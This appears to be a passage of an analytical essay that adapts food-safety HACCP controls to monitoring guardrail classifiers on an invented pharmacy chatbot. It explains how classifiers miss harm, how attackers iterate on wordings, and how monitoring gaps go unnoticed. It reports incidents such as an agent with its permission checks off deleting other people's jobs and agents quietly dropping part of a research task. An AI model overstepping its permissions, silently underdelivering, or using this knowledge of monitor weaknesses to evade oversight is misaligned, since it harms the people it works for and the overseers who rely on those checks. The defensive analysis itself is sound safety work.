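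At three minutes each, that is 300,000 hours, or 150 people working for a year. (If exactly five misses sit in one closed batch of 10 million, 4.5 million different exchanges would be enough, which is no more practical.)

Reviewers are much more likely to find misses if they read more of the exchanges that scored just below the threshold. If three of the five misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges, reading 6,300 of those gives a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. This would still take one person about eight weeks, so a slower and more accurate classifier should score them first and pass only the worst to reviewers.

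The sample should also include some exchanges with low scores. To estimate the total number of misses, the pharmacy weights each miss it finds by 1 divided by the chance of selecting that exchange. If it reads all 10,000 exchanges in the top band and one in 1,000 of the rest, a miss in the top band counts as 1 and a miss among the rest counts as 1,000. If reviewers find no misses in the 9,990 low-scoring exchanges they read, the 95% upper bound for that group is still about 3,000 misses. Weighted sampling is therefore good at finding examples to learn from, but it can't show that few misses remain. Confident misses, like those of GuardChain's first classifier, would all be in the low-scoring group.

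Complaints, calls to the pharmacists, and a different kind of classifier can all help to choose what to read there, because none of them depends on the first classifier's score.

When Anthropic checks its own employees' use of agents, it samples some types of activity more than others, at rates the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). One monitor checks 25% of the exchanges from common coding agents in which a tool call might have real effects. Coverage falls to 0.2% for other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and Anthropic checks another 0.02% of all traffic, though not consistently. Researchers read about 50 cases a week, which is feasible because a second-stage filter reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185. In two cases, the filter also discarded most of the true detections.

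thezvi objects that some of the traffic outside the monitors is predictable, and wants every output to have at least a small chance of review. There is a statistical reason for this as well. If some type of traffic has no chance of selection, no amount of reviewing elsewhere can give an estimate of what it contains.

### Trying out a new version on live traffic

Replacing a classifier is risky because the new one may have different weaknesses even if its flag rate is the same. The pharmacy can therefore run the new classifier in a shadow deployment first, as Anthropic did for its production system, while still using the old one to make decisions.

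The most useful exchanges to review are those on which the two versions disagree. Suppose each version flags 500 exchanges in a million, and 300 of those are the same. The flag rate hasn't changed, but the new version would treat 400 exchanges differently. Reviewing those 400 takes about 20 hours and shows which version is right more often. This review won't find harm that both versions miss, so the pharmacy should also run its known-answer tests on the new version.

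A shadow deployment can't fully test a new classifier. If the old classifier stops an answer halfway, the new one never receives the rest. The test also can't show how customers would react to the new classifier's refusals, for instance by rephrasing, because customers never receive them. The pharmacy could therefore let the new version control 1% of traffic and monitor it for a day before increasing its share.

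Anthropic's internal flag would have been much less harmful if it had turned off blocking but left logging on, as a shadow deployment does. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* likewise recommends that no switch for blocking should ever affect the logs.

### How earlier failures came to light

Anthropic has described several other safety failures, most of which did not involve guardrail classifiers. The Next Web reports that contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. The key gave them access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

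In another case, filters that should have removed certain transcripts from training data were misconfigured for several generations of models. According to thezvi, staff found out while investigating a new model's odd behaviour. An unmonitored agent with its permission checks off was noticed when it deleted other people's jobs. In a fourth case, agents quietly stopped doing part of a research task, and three days passed before someone wondered about the slow progress and read their shared notebook.

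*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* concludes that the detection systems set up in advance were almost never the first to detect a problem. These cases fit that conclusion, but they can't show how often alarms work, because a fault that an alarm catches in five minutes rarely appears in a public report. They do show that a failure can last a long time while the dashboard shows nothing wrong. Anthropic says that discovering the classifier gap makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist. The Next Web adds that no rival has published anything comparable, so it is unclear whether other companies have fewer gaps or just haven't looked for them.

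Anthropic's response includes prevention as well as more monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The pharmacy's software could similarly block the assistant from starting on any route without a classifier, unless that route is on the exemption list.

### Block or pass when the classifier is down

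The pharmacy has to decide in advance what the service does when a check returns no score. If the service lets the answer through, neither customers nor staff notice, so the outage may last. If it blocks the answer, customers complain within minutes, which alerts staff to the outage. For a check on a serious hazard, this faster detection is a reason to block, in addition to the harm that blocking prevents.

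The right choice still depends on the check. Record lookups should stop when the permission check is down, because nobody can undo a disclosure. Orders can wait, since a refill that is an hour late rarely matters. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend blocking by default when it is unclear where an instruction came from. This also applies to an order placed after the model has read a leaflet. Answers about delivery times can go out unchecked.

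Blocking is dangerous for a customer who has taken too many tablets. To prepare for this, a pharmacist can write a fixed message in advance that gives the emergency number and the poison line. The message doesn't depend on the model or the classifier, so it works even if both fail.

The service also needs a rule for short faults. If one check in 1,000 times out, the service can retry it once and hold the answer if the retry also fails. The software should log each timeout as an error, because a growing number may be the first sign of a larger fault.

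### Rolling back and re-examining traffic

If a new version fails its tests, staff should return to the last version that passed. They need to restore the classifier, its policy text and its threshold together. The old version will still miss what it missed before, so staff should check the hazard log before they rely on it for long.

They then have to deal with the exchanges since the last successful test, as the factory does with chicken cooked since the last good reading. The longer the gap between tests, the more messages they have to re-examine. At 100,000 messages a day, testing every ten minutes leaves up to about 700, and testing once a day leaves up to 100,000.

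Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over all 133 million messages that people had sent in the affected period. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged as high risk, all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served harmless or harmful purposes. This is fairly reassuring, but the review had its own miss rate, and staff read only transcripts that the model had flagged. The red-teaming transcripts could have helped to estimate that rate by showing how many harmful requests Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

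Re-examination prevents less harm with an assistant than in a factory, because customers can act on an answer within minutes. A factory can hold chicken in the warehouse or recall it from shops before most of it is eaten. The pharmacy can also hold parcels, and it can delete a false note from the assistant's memory. But a customer who read a wrong dose at 10:35 may have swallowed the tablets by 10:40, and the pharmacy can then only phone them. Staff should therefore re-examine dose answers first and have contact details at hand.

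This is also why the pharmacy needs different test schedules for the controls on parcels and on answers. Parcels leave at fixed times, so the pharmacy can test its order rules just before each dispatch and hold the parcels until the rules pass. It can't delay an answer in a conversation for ten minutes to wait for the next test.

### A monitoring plan for the pharmacy

The plan below covers the critical points from the hazard table, plus the dose rule that the pharmacy added when its classifier proved too weak. It assumes that the two misuse classifiers met their joint limit in testing. The intervals are examples.

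| Critical point | Is it running? | Does it detect the hazard? | If either check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check on record lookups | Every lookup has a stored result | Every ten minutes, one test customer requests another's record by each route | Close record lookup, recheck all lookups since the last good test, and inform anyone whose records a stranger saw |
| Rules on orders | Every order has a result for prescription, quantity and address | Before each dispatch, one invalid test order for each rule | Hold all parcels and rerun the rules on stored orders |
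| Dose rule | Every answer about an amount has a matching entry in the dose table | Every ten minutes, a prepared answer with a wrong amount | Send dose questions to a pharmacist, recheck earlier answers, and phone affected customers |
| Input and exchange classifiers for misuse | Every exchange has both scores, with versions | Clear cases every ten minutes and 150 fresh cases a week | Roll back, or refuse questions about controlled medicines, and rescore exchanges since the last good test |

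The engineer on call can stop any of these functions without asking permission, and the duty pharmacist decides whom to phone. When no pharmacist is on duty, dose questions get the table's maximum or no answer. The chart of flag rates and the nightly sample of unflagged exchanges are not in the table. They can point to problems, but an odd result in either is a reason to investigate the next morning, not to close the service.

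For each failure, staff record the time of the last good test, the number of exchanges they re-examined, what they found, the cause and who approved the restart. They also keep the results of tests that passed, so a missing result counts as a failure, as in the kitchen that forgot to take the temperature of its hot food. Kasneci and Kasneci would also record the rule that authorised each action the assistant takes.

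Privacy rules limit how long the pharmacy can keep conversations. If it deletes them after 30 days and then discovers an eleven-month gap, it can re-examine only the last month. Once staff remove customers' identities, the counts, scores and version numbers contain no health details, so the pharmacy can keep them longer. These records would show how long the gap lasted and how many exchanges it affected, but not what the assistant told anyone.

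## Does a learned classifier behave like a control step in a food plant?

A thermometer can show that an oven is working, but the pharmacy also has to test whether its classifiers still detect harm. The two controls measure different things, which limits how much of HACCP the pharmacy can borrow from the factory.

### Temperatures and scores

Heating apple cider to 71 °C (160 °F) for 3 seconds is enough to cut the bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7 by a factor of 100,000, according to Penn State University (2010). A juice plant that relies on this figure makes several assumptions, each of which is less justified for a classifier.

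A control step in a juice plant relies on measuring temperature separately from the hazard, which is bacteria. Staff can check the thermometer against a reference thermometer without knowing anything about the juice. A classifier's score, however, is itself an estimate of the hazard, so staff can check it only against people's judgments of what is harmful, and people disagree about the difficult cases.

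The plant also assumes that heat will kill the bacteria as well next month as it does today. This depends on conditions such as acidity, and the FDA says in the same material that less acidic juices, with a pH above 4.0, may need new validation studies. A plant can measure the pH of every batch, but nobody has a complete list of the message properties that affect a classifier's score.

Even the meaning of a score depends on the traffic. Suppose a classifier is calibrated, so three quarters of the messages that score 0.75 are harmful. If harmful messages become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, the odds that a message with that score is harmful fall from 3:1 to 0.3:1, or from 75% to 23%. The miss rate stays the same here, because harmful messages still get the same scores. It can change when people word their requests differently, or when an update to the main model changes the style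 of its answers. In tests by Majhi and colleagues, most classifiers caught far fewer attacks from unfamiliar sources.

Finally, plant staff assume that meeting the limit contains the hazard. Juice that stays at 71 °C for long enough has been treated adequately, and a lower reading means that the process has failed. A classifier is meant to find suspicious content, so a score above the threshold doesn't mean that it has failed. A score below the threshold may mean that the message is harmless or that the classifier has missed the harm, and staff can't tell which from the score.

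A classifier's threshold is therefore a machine setting and makes a poor critical limit. The pharmacy should set its critical limits on things staff can observe that reveal a failure: whether every exchange has a score, whether the tested version produced it, and whether the classifier still catches the test cases. A metal detector is a better comparison than an oven, since staff choose its sensitivity and then judge it by whether it finds a steel test ball. Even this comparison makes the classifier look more reliable than it is, because harmful text keeps changing, while the ball produces much the same signal every day.

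### A 100,000-fold reduction

Food scientists describe the strength of a step like pasteurisation as a log reduction, which counts how many times the step divides the hazard by ten:

log reduction = log10(amount before / amount after)

A 5-log reduction cuts 1,000,000 bacteria to 10. The eCFR's *Process controls*, a section of the US federal juice regulations, requires at least that much. A classifier's miss rate is the share of the hazard that remains, so it can be expressed on the same scale. A miss rate of 10% is a 1-log reduction, and 1% is a 2-log reduction.

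| Control | Share that gets through | Log reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Juice treatment under the US rule | 0.001% or less | 5 or more |
| Classifier that would keep the pharmacy's dangerous dose advice to one case a year | 0.027% | 3.6 |
| FoodGuard-4B on jailbreaks that don't encode the text | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| Best systems in BELLS-O | 4% to 7% | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Four guard models on requests that Gemma 4 refused only when they were blunt | 44.5% to 93.3% | 0.03 to 0.35 |

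If the juice rule applied to classifiers, the relevant figure would be something like the last row. The rule requires the 5-log reduction in the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to occur in the juice, not on average across many microbes. The FDA gives *E. coli* O157:H7 as an example. The equivalent for a classifier is its miss rate on the hardest kind of harmful request that customers are likely to send. The reduction must also be consistent and last for the juice's shelf life, even if customers store it somewhat badly. Similarly, a classifier's miss rate would have to hold until the next tested version, including for misspelled and rambling messages.

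The reduction the pharmacy needs for each hazard depends on how much harm arrives and how much it can accept, so it doesn't need five logs for every hazard. Its limit on misuse allows 2% of serious attempts to succeed, which requires only 1.7 logs, and a good pair of classifiers might achieve that. Dose advice requires 3.6 logs, far more than any system in the table achieves.

Heating food for longer kills more bacteria. If 3 seconds at 71 °C gives a 5-log reduction, every 0.6 seconds kills about 90% of the remaining bacteria, and 6 seconds would give a reduction of roughly 10 logs. Running the same classifier twice on the same text, however, usually gives the same score, so the second run catches nothing more. Adding a different classifier helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses.

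Log reductions are also much easier to demonstrate for bacteria than for a classifier. A laboratory can add ten million cells to a sample, treat it and count about a hundred survivors. To show with 95% confidence that its classifier's miss rate is below 0.001%, the pharmacy would need to test it on about 300,000 independent harmful cases and find no misses. A language model could write that many, but a large share would probably be near copies.

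A log reduction for a classifier also means little without a false positive rate. Pasteurised juice can still be sold, whereas a classifier that blocks everything lets no harm through but leaves customers with no answers.

Other parts of the juice rule carry over more easily. The FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HAACP)* (2001), which introduced the rule, reports NACMCF's advice that juice shipped in bulk tankers needs the full treatment after the journey, before final packing. The pharmacy would need a similar repeat check if its software translated or shortened an answer after the exchange classifier had passed it, because a bad translation, for example, can drop the word "not".

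Citrus processors may treat the surface of the fruit instead of the juice, but then they must regularly test the juice for ordinary *E. coli*. Under the rule in the eCFR, if two samples in a series of seven are positive, the process is considered inadequate and the processor must immediately switch to one that treats the juice itself. An input classifier has a similar weakness, because it checks the request but the harm may be in the answer. A pharmacy that relied on an input classifier could test the answers regularly, define a failing result in advance and keep an exchange classifier ready to take over. It would need a more sensitive test than the citrus rule, because when one juice sample in ten is positive, a series of seven has only about a 15% chance of containing two or more positives.

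### Steps that only reduce the hazard

William Sperber, who began doing hazard analyses for Pillsbury in 1972, later objected to using HACCP everywhere. Sperber (2005), in *HACCP does not work from Farm to Table*, argues that its success in food processing created false expectations for the rest of the supply chain. Most other steps lack a definitive control, so Sperber would call most of the safety measures there prerequisite programmes, even though they are useful. Johnson's *History, HACCP and the Food Safety Con Job*, an activist's essay that quotes the body of the paper, gives cooking, drying, acidification and refining as Sperber's examples of effective controls.

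The food scientist Dean Cliver goes further in *HACCP Is Dead*, an opinion piece for the Institute of Food Technologists. In the space programme, a critical control point had to prevent or eliminate the hazard. When regulators later required HACCP plans for foods without such a step, some in the industry redefined the term to include measures that only reduce the hazard to an acceptable level. Cliver says this usually worked until the next outbreak or recall, and that it turned HACCP into a hollow acronym. He favours irradiating raw ground beef and poultry, which he thinks would eliminate the hazard.

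Neither of the pharmacy's misuse classifiers could be a critical control point by Cliver's standard, because each only reduces the hazard. The Codex definitions are broader, and so is the FDA's account of HACCP, which explicitly includes reducing a hazard to an acceptable level. A pair of classifiers that meets the pharmacy's 2% limit would qualify under both. What the classifiers are called matters less than whether staff understand that some harm will still get through.

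Food Safety Magazine's *BEYOND HACCP* (2002) suggests a way to avoid that confusion. It notes that critical control points can eliminate a hazard, exclude it, reduce it or only delay its growth, and that most decision trees don't record which. The pharmacy could record the effect of each control in its hazard table, with "excludes" beside the permission check and "reduces" beside the classifiers. The article also describes the opposite abuse, in which plants classify nearly everything as a prerequisite and keep only the metal detector as a critical point. A pharmacy that used Sperber's argument as an excuse to monitor its classifiers less would make the same mistake.

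*Salmonella* in raw poultry shows how hard it is to manage a hazard that no step eliminates. The USDA Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Proposed Regulatory Framework to Reduce Salmonella Illnesses Attributable to Poultry* (2022) reports that the number of chicken samples with *Salmonella* fell by more than half between 2017 and 2021. The estimated number of human infections nevertheless stayed at about 1.35 million a year.

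The flat total is weaker evidence than it appears. FSIS attributes almost 17% of foodborne *Salmonella* illnesses to chicken, so even if those illnesses had halved, the foodborne total would have fallen by only about 8%, which a rough national estimate could miss. But FSIS also gives reasons its measure may be a poor guide to illness. The older tests showed only whether *Salmonella* was present, although heavily contaminated meat is more likely to make people sick. There are also over 2,500 types of *Salmonella*, and just three cause a third of the illnesses.

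The pharmacy could have the same problem if it counted every miss equally. Its overall miss rate might halve because a new classifier catches more rude messages, while the few answers that could kill someone still get through. It should report misses separately by hazard and severity.

FSIS proposed a new framework for raw poultry in August 2024 and withdrew it the following April (*Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products*, 2025). The agency has since turned to a voluntary pilot, described in its *Constituent Update* (2026), in which plants can either measure *Salmonella* throughout their process or add a validated critical control point that prevents, reduces or eliminates it. Validation requires scientific evidence that the treatment works under stated conditions, and the plant must demonstrate that it can achieve those conditions. A supplier's published test of a guard model is at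 best the scientific evidence. The pharmacy still has to demonstrate on its own traffic that it can achieve the conditions of the test.

In *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is*, Marler objects that the pilot collects data without committing the agency to act. Marler is a lawyer whose firm petitioned FSIS in 2020 to treat 31 types of *Salmonella* as adulterants, so he has a stake in the dispute. He also criticises the federal appeals court in the Supreme Beef case for relying on consumers to cook the meat properly. A pharmacy that lets weak dose advice through and tells customers to check the leaflet relies on them similarly. The pharmacy has less excuse, because cooking kills the bacteria even if the cook doesn't know they are there, whereas a customer who trusts the advice may never open the leaflet.

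### Removing a tool or a data source

Cliver recalls that the space programme excluded foods for which it could find no adequate control point. The pharmacy can likewise leave out features it can't adequately control, which doesn't require recognising harmful messages. If it removes the order tool, no message can make the assistant place an order. If it removes record lookup, the assistant can't use it to reveal a neighbour's prescriptions, though the pharmacy must also make sure that those records don't reach the model by another route, such as its saved memory.

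Removing a data source can be less effective. If the pharmacy removes its leaflet library, a tampered leaflet can no longer mislead the model. But the model can still answer questions about ibuprofen from what it learned in training, and it might make more dose errors without the leaflets.

Harmful text is the hardest to eliminate. If the pharmacy decides that the assistant will no longer discuss doses, the service needs a classifier to recognise questions about them, and the classifier will miss some. The pharmacy could avoid this by giving up free text. Customers would choose questions from a menu, and software would show answers written by pharmacists. The pharmacists could still make mistakes, but they could check every answer before any customer saw it.

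This would remove most of the reason for using a language model. Some customers might also take their questions to a general chatbot without the pharmacy's checks, so the hazard could move elsewhere instead of disappearing.

A language model service can therefore have steps that eliminate a hazard, but mainly hazards that depend on what the model can do and which data it can reach. In Sperber's terms, the pharmacy's order system resembles a food processing plant, where definitive controls exist, and its conversations are closer to a farm, which lacks them.

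### Is an output classifier just finished-product inspection?

An output classifier checks finished text, so it resembles the finished-food testing that food plants relied on before HACCP. *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, an essay on Futurium, the European Commission's discussion platform, classes output classifiers, red-teaming and evaluations as inspection, which finds defects but doesn't prevent them. It draws on W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who taught Japanese manufacturers to stop depending on inspection for quality, and argues that inspection never keeps up as a product spreads. The essay recommends changing the model's internal workings instead. It promotes the author's own system for doing this but gives no results.

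The FDA made a similar point when it wrote that "safety cannot be effectively inspected into foods", but it was answering people who wanted more government inspections instead of HACCP. An inspector visits a plant on a few days and sees only part of what it makes, so the FDA's sentence is not an argument against a machine that checks every package.

The objections to laboratory testing also apply poorly to an output classifier, because it can check every answer before the customer sees it. The pharmacy can run more copies of the classifier as traffic grows. The essay's argument about capacity is stronger for human reviewers, who can't be added as easily. Food plants already use a metal detector to check every finished pack automatically, and they treat it as a critical control point.

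Checking every item doesn't answer Deming's objection, because the classifier doesn't change how many dangerous answers the main model produces. If the classifier misses 10% of them and an update to the main model doubles the dangerous answers from 10 to 20 a day, the number that reach customers rises from one to two. Pasteurisation has the same limitation, since a fixed log reduction leaves more surviving microbes in dirtier juice. This is partly why citrus processors who treat the fruit's surface may count the reduction only after they have washed the fruit and removed damaged pieces. The pharmacy also needs both prevention, such as copying doses from a table, and a final check.

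Inspection and prevention can support each other. When a metal detector rejects five packs in an hour, staff look for a broken blade. Pharmacy staff should likewise check the leaflet and the dose table for an error if the exchange classifier withholds five wrong doses of the same medicine. If the pharmacy keeps blocking the same mistake without fixing its cause, it is using the classifier for the kind of inspection Deming opposed. Remy Wehrung, who replied to the essay on Futurium, writes that high-risk industries usually combine safe design, monitoring during use and later oversight.

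### Random and systematic failures

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) raises a more general objection to borrowing safety methods. Techniques such as FMEA come from hardware, where engineers can measure how often parts fail at random. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they originate in the design and recur under the same conditions. HACCP descends partly from FMEA, so the objection could apply to it as well.

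A temperature probe may break from wear, and its past record helps predict how often. When it breaks, a spare will probably still work. But if a classifier passes "Yes, that's fine" as the answer to a question about sixteen paracetamol tablets, it will probably pass the same exchange tomorrow, and so will an identical spare. A miss rate of 2% therefore doesn't mean that every harmful exchange has a 2% chance of getting through. The classifier may miss some kinds nearly every time and others almost never, so its miss rate depends on the mix of harmful exchanges it receives.

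A food plant can fix a broken probe by replacing it, but restarting a classifier doesn't change what it learned. Corrective action for a classifier means retraining it, rewriting its policy, or adding another control for the cases it misses.

Khlaaf also doubts that ordinary software methods are enough. Engineers can often work out what a program will do from its design, but a learned model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. Khlaaf therefore recommends assessing the whole system within an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions a system is designed to handle. Developers state these conditions because a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm.

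The pharmacy could limit its assistant to adults who write in English about medicines it sells, in conversations of at most ten turns, and send everyone else to a pharmacist. Software can count the turns exactly and usually identify the language. It can't reliably tell whether the tablets are for an adult or a child, so the pharmacy would have to ask, and the customer might not answer truthfully. A stated domain makes testing more manageable, but customers can use the service outside it without anyone noticing.

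Khlaaf's objection is strongest against treating a classifier's miss rate like the breakdown rate of a part. HACCP doesn't depend on that assumption, because it can also catch systematic failures. If a conveyor belt is set too fast, for example, every piece of chicken gets too little heat until someone corrects the speed, and checking the core temperature against its limit reveals the problem. HACCP can help with a classifier's systematic failures too, but only those that the pharmacy's tests can reveal.

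Some HACCP practices don't depend on the physics of the control, so they can also apply to a classifier. The FDA notes that records over days or weeks can reveal a slow fall in a critical temperature, and the pharmacy's weekly test results can show a similar decline in a classifier's performance. The FDA also says that HACCP makes the processor responsible for safe food and the agency responsible for checking compliance. A pharmacy that rents both its model and its classifier needs to divide responsibility just as clearly. The supplier can be responsible for announcing updates, but the pharmacy has to decide which hazards matter, set the limits and stop the service when a control fails.

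Complete records can still be falsely reassuring, as the poultry figures suggest. The pharmacy should therefore record every injury or near miss that customers report to its pharmacists, and compare those reports with its test results. If the miss rate falls for a year but reported injuries don't, the tests may be measuring the wrong thing.

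## What does a deliberate attacker change?

Sometimes people deliberately make a test give a misleading result. The British Standards Institution's *Guide to protecting and defending food and drink from deliberate attack* (2017) describes how fraudsters in 2008 used melamine in milk. Melamine contains nitrogen, which raised the protein reading. More than 50,000 babies went to hospital after drinking contaminated formula, and six died. The protein test may have been adequate for ordinary milk, but it relied on nobody adding nitrogen from another source.

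Unlike bacteria in an oven, someone who wants dangerous help from the pharmacy's assistant can adapt by reading a refusal and sending a different request. The pharmacy measured its miss rates on fixed test cases, so those rates don't account for this adaptation.

### What a thousand tries can do

Suppose each new wording has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of a thousand succeeds is:

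1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

An attacker would have an even chance of succeeding after about 700 tries and a 95% chance after about 3,000. If 2% of serious attempts succeeded, which is the pharmacy's own limit for misuse, an attacker would have an even chance after 35 tries. That limit is reasonable for people who ask once and give up, but it offers little protection against someone who can spend an afternoon trying.

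In practice, an attacker's attempts are not independent. Repeating the same text adds almost nothing to the chance of success, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may be much more likely to succeed on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

Attackers can also reuse an attack that works. If finding it takes 1,000 tries and 500 other people then each copy it once, 1,500 tries produce 501 harmful answers, a success rate of 33%. The miss rate on the pharmacy's test set would still be 0.1%. The pharmacy therefore learns little about a determined attacker from the average miss rate, and would learn more by measuring how much effort the first success takes.

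### Hours and vulnerabilities per thousand queries

Cunningham and colleagues measure effort by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand red-team queries and by the hours participants report spending to find each one. They count queries only from participants whom the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, because others may have been using the free access for something else. With a rate, they can compare systems that received different amounts of testing.

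But the rate mixes skilled participants with unskilled ones. Participants spent about 1,736 hours in total on the production system, but the single high-risk find took only 30. A pharmacy that relied on the total would expect an attacker to need most of a working year. The 30-hour figure would suggest an attack within a week, but it leaves out everyone who tried and failed. The two figures also come from different sources. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the total from usage logs in five-minute blocks, so it probably misses time people spent thinking away from the keyboard.

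Participants sent about 114 queries an hour on average, or one every half minute, so some of them probably used scripts. With a script, a person may not have to do much work even if the rate per thousand queries is low.

The measures can also conflict. The two-stage system had the same rate as the single exchange classifier before it, but its high-risk vulnerabilities took less time to find, 33 hours on average. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time of all their systems. This is weak evidence, because that system had only one find. The quickest of five finds will usually be quicker than a single find, even if the systems are equally strong.

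Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems from one developer, and people who adapted their attacks found at least one high-risk vulnerability in each. The test conditions affect this result. The maximum prize was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign, and someone with another motive might persist for longer. For the later systems, participants received sample questions with the marking criteria, which a real attacker would not have.

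Neither measure shows how useful the resulting answers are. Getting around the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and 49% with another. Worse answers may hinder someone trying to build a weapon, but at the pharmacy, a wrong dose can be more dangerous than a right one.

The pharmacy could hire two experienced testers for 40 hours each. If they found nothing, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 3/80 per hour, or one success every 27 hours. This assumes that success is equally likely in every hour and that attackers are no better than the testers. Even then, a similarly skilled attacker could succeed in three or four working days.

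### Why food law has a separate rule for attacks

US food law treats accidents and attacks separately. The 2015 preventive-controls rule, issued under the 2011 Food Safety Modernization Act, mainly covers accidental hazards. It is broader than HACCP because it can require controls outside the critical control points, such as supplier checks, and many of these need no critical limit. A plant can correct a minor lapse without the full corrective-action procedure if the lapse doesn't threaten public health. The pharmacy could manage its leaflet scan this way, with a schedule and a person in charge but no numerical limit.

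Preventive controls still depend on judging which hazards are likely enough to need one. Mass poisoning would often fail that test, since FDA's *FSMA Final Rule for Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* describes such attacks as "not likely to occur". The agency therefore wrote a separate rule, 21 CFR Part 121, for attacks intended to cause wide-scale harm to public health. The current text, in eCFR's *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2016), requires a company to evaluate every step of its process on at least three criteria:

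1. How severe and widespread the harm to public health would be if someone added a contaminant.
2. How much physical access people have to the product.
3. How able an attacker would be to contaminate it successfully.

The assessment must consider an attacker who works inside the company. A step is an actionable process step if it has a significant vulnerability and needs a control to prevent or greatly reduce that vulnerability. The company must write down why it did or did not choose each step.

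The criteria don't include the likelihood of an attack. FDA also didn't know how many attacks the rule would prevent when it estimated the rule's benefits, so *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2016) calculates how many the rule would have to prevent to justify a cost of $280 million to $490 million a year. It would have to prevent 28 to 48 attacks a year if they resembled past American cases, but only one every 270 to 460 years if each killed thousands of people.

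The pharmacy can make the same calculation. If a control costs $5,000 a year and a successful attack would cost $500,000, the control pays for itself if it prevents one attack in a century. The pharmacy still has to judge whether it is plausible that the control would do so, but this is easier than estimating how often someone will attack.

The rule's first draft let companies rely on a list of four vulnerable activities, such as mixing and storing liquids. After public comments, the FDA dropped the list from the final rule but still allowed companies to use it in their assessments. A similar list for language models might include tool calls and retrieved documents. It would be a useful start, but the pharmacy would still have to examine its own steps.

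In some circumstances, Part 121 lets a company keep only exception records, which show when a control was not working. The pharmacy also needs records of successful checks, because exception records miss failures that nobody notices. For example, Anthropic's classifiers failed to run on its feedback platforms for eleven months without anyone noticing, so a log of known exceptions would have been empty.

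### Thinking like the attacker

The British guide, PAS 96, uses threat assessment critical control points (TACCP). The guide separates hazards, caused by accident, incompetence or ignorance, from threats, caused by ill intent. According to the 2017 edition, HACCP has proved effective against accidental contamination, but companies have not routinely used it against deliberate attacks. A team using TACCP asks who might attack, how they might do it, where the company is vulnerable and how to stop them.

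An attacker can choose a step after the last effective control. BSI describes a 1984 case in which members of a sect in Oregon contaminated food in ten salad bars to influence a local election, and 751 people fell ill. Better cooking at a factory would not have helped. Teams use the HACCP decision tree to check whether a later step will remove the hazard, but they also have to check whether someone could add it after that step.

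Under PAS 96, the team rates a threat's likelihood from 1 to 5, and also rates its impact. The likelihood rating depends partly on whether the attacker could gain access, would fear detection or would prefer another target. The pharmacy's assistant may currently be safe from some misuse because other chatbots are easier to exploit. If those chatbots became harder to exploit, attackers could turn to the pharmacy's assistant even if nothing had changed at the pharmacy.

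Different deterrents also work on different attackers. The guide suggests that surprise inspections may discourage an opportunist, whereas an extremist may not mind being caught and fears only failure. A customer who wants extra tablets under their own name risks losing their account, but someone using a stolen account has much less to fear from suspension, so the pharmacy has to make it harder for that person to succeed.

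BSI revised the guide in 2026. BSI's *New guidance helps food and drink sector boost resilience to cyber threats* (2026) summarises how to judge an attacker by motivation, capability, opportunity and deterrence. Leathers and Harris (2026), in *Food crime, food defence and food fraud*, report that the new edition replaces the term "critical controls" with "proportionate controls" and lists cybercrime as the most likely threat. According to BSI's *Food defence protection and prevention from deliberate acts guide* (2026), the method assumes that a company already has a preventive system such as HACCP and adds a layer to it. The pharmacy should likewise keep its hazard table and add a second one for attackers.

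### Which of the pharmacy's control points change rank

Part 121 covers only wide-scale harm to public health. The pharmacy would also care about harm to one customer, but scale is still useful for ranking. In the table below, "access" means access to software and accounts instead of food. The ratings are again judgments about an invented service.

| Control point | Possible harm | Who has access | What an attacker needs | Rank for accidents | Rank for attacks |
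|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the dose table | Wrong doses for everyone who asks about a medicine | Pharmacists and engineers | One altered number | Not listed | Highest |
| Classifier settings | No protection on a whole route | Engineers | One altered setting | Not listed | Highest |
| Leaflet library | Bad advice to everyone who asks about a medicine | Staff and manufacturers | Text that passes the checks | Not critical | High |
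| Log review | Unlimited tries at misuse | Any customer | Time or many accounts | Not critical | High |
| Misuse classifiers | Dangerous help, first for one person and then for those who copy the method | Any customer | One wording that works | Critical together | High |
| Rules on orders | One unwanted refill per prescription each month | Any customer, or a planted leaflet | A valid prescription on the account | Critical | Lower |

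A deliberate attacker increases the risk to the dose table most. If an employee changes a maximum from eight tablets to eighteen, the dose rule will enforce the wrong number. The prepared test answers won't reveal the change unless one of them covers that medicine. The pharmacy should require two pharmacists to approve each change, and compare the table every night with a copy that the table's editors can't alter.

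The original table omitted the classifier settings because they are not a step between prompt and log. A second engineer should approve any change that weakens a check. BSI considers a disgruntled insider more likely to want to embarrass the organization or cause it financial loss than to harm the public, but an insider could do both by switching off a classifier.

Log review matters more against a deliberate attacker because the attacker usually fails many times before succeeding. If a successful attack takes 700 tries over a week, a nightly review has several chances to notice the attempts before one succeeds.

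The rules on orders matter less here because they leave an attacker little to gain from the assistant. They remain critical in the HACCP plan because an ordinary mistake could still send someone the wrong medicine. The permission check on customer records is critical in both plans, but it can't detect someone who has logged in with a stolen password, so the system also needs better login security.

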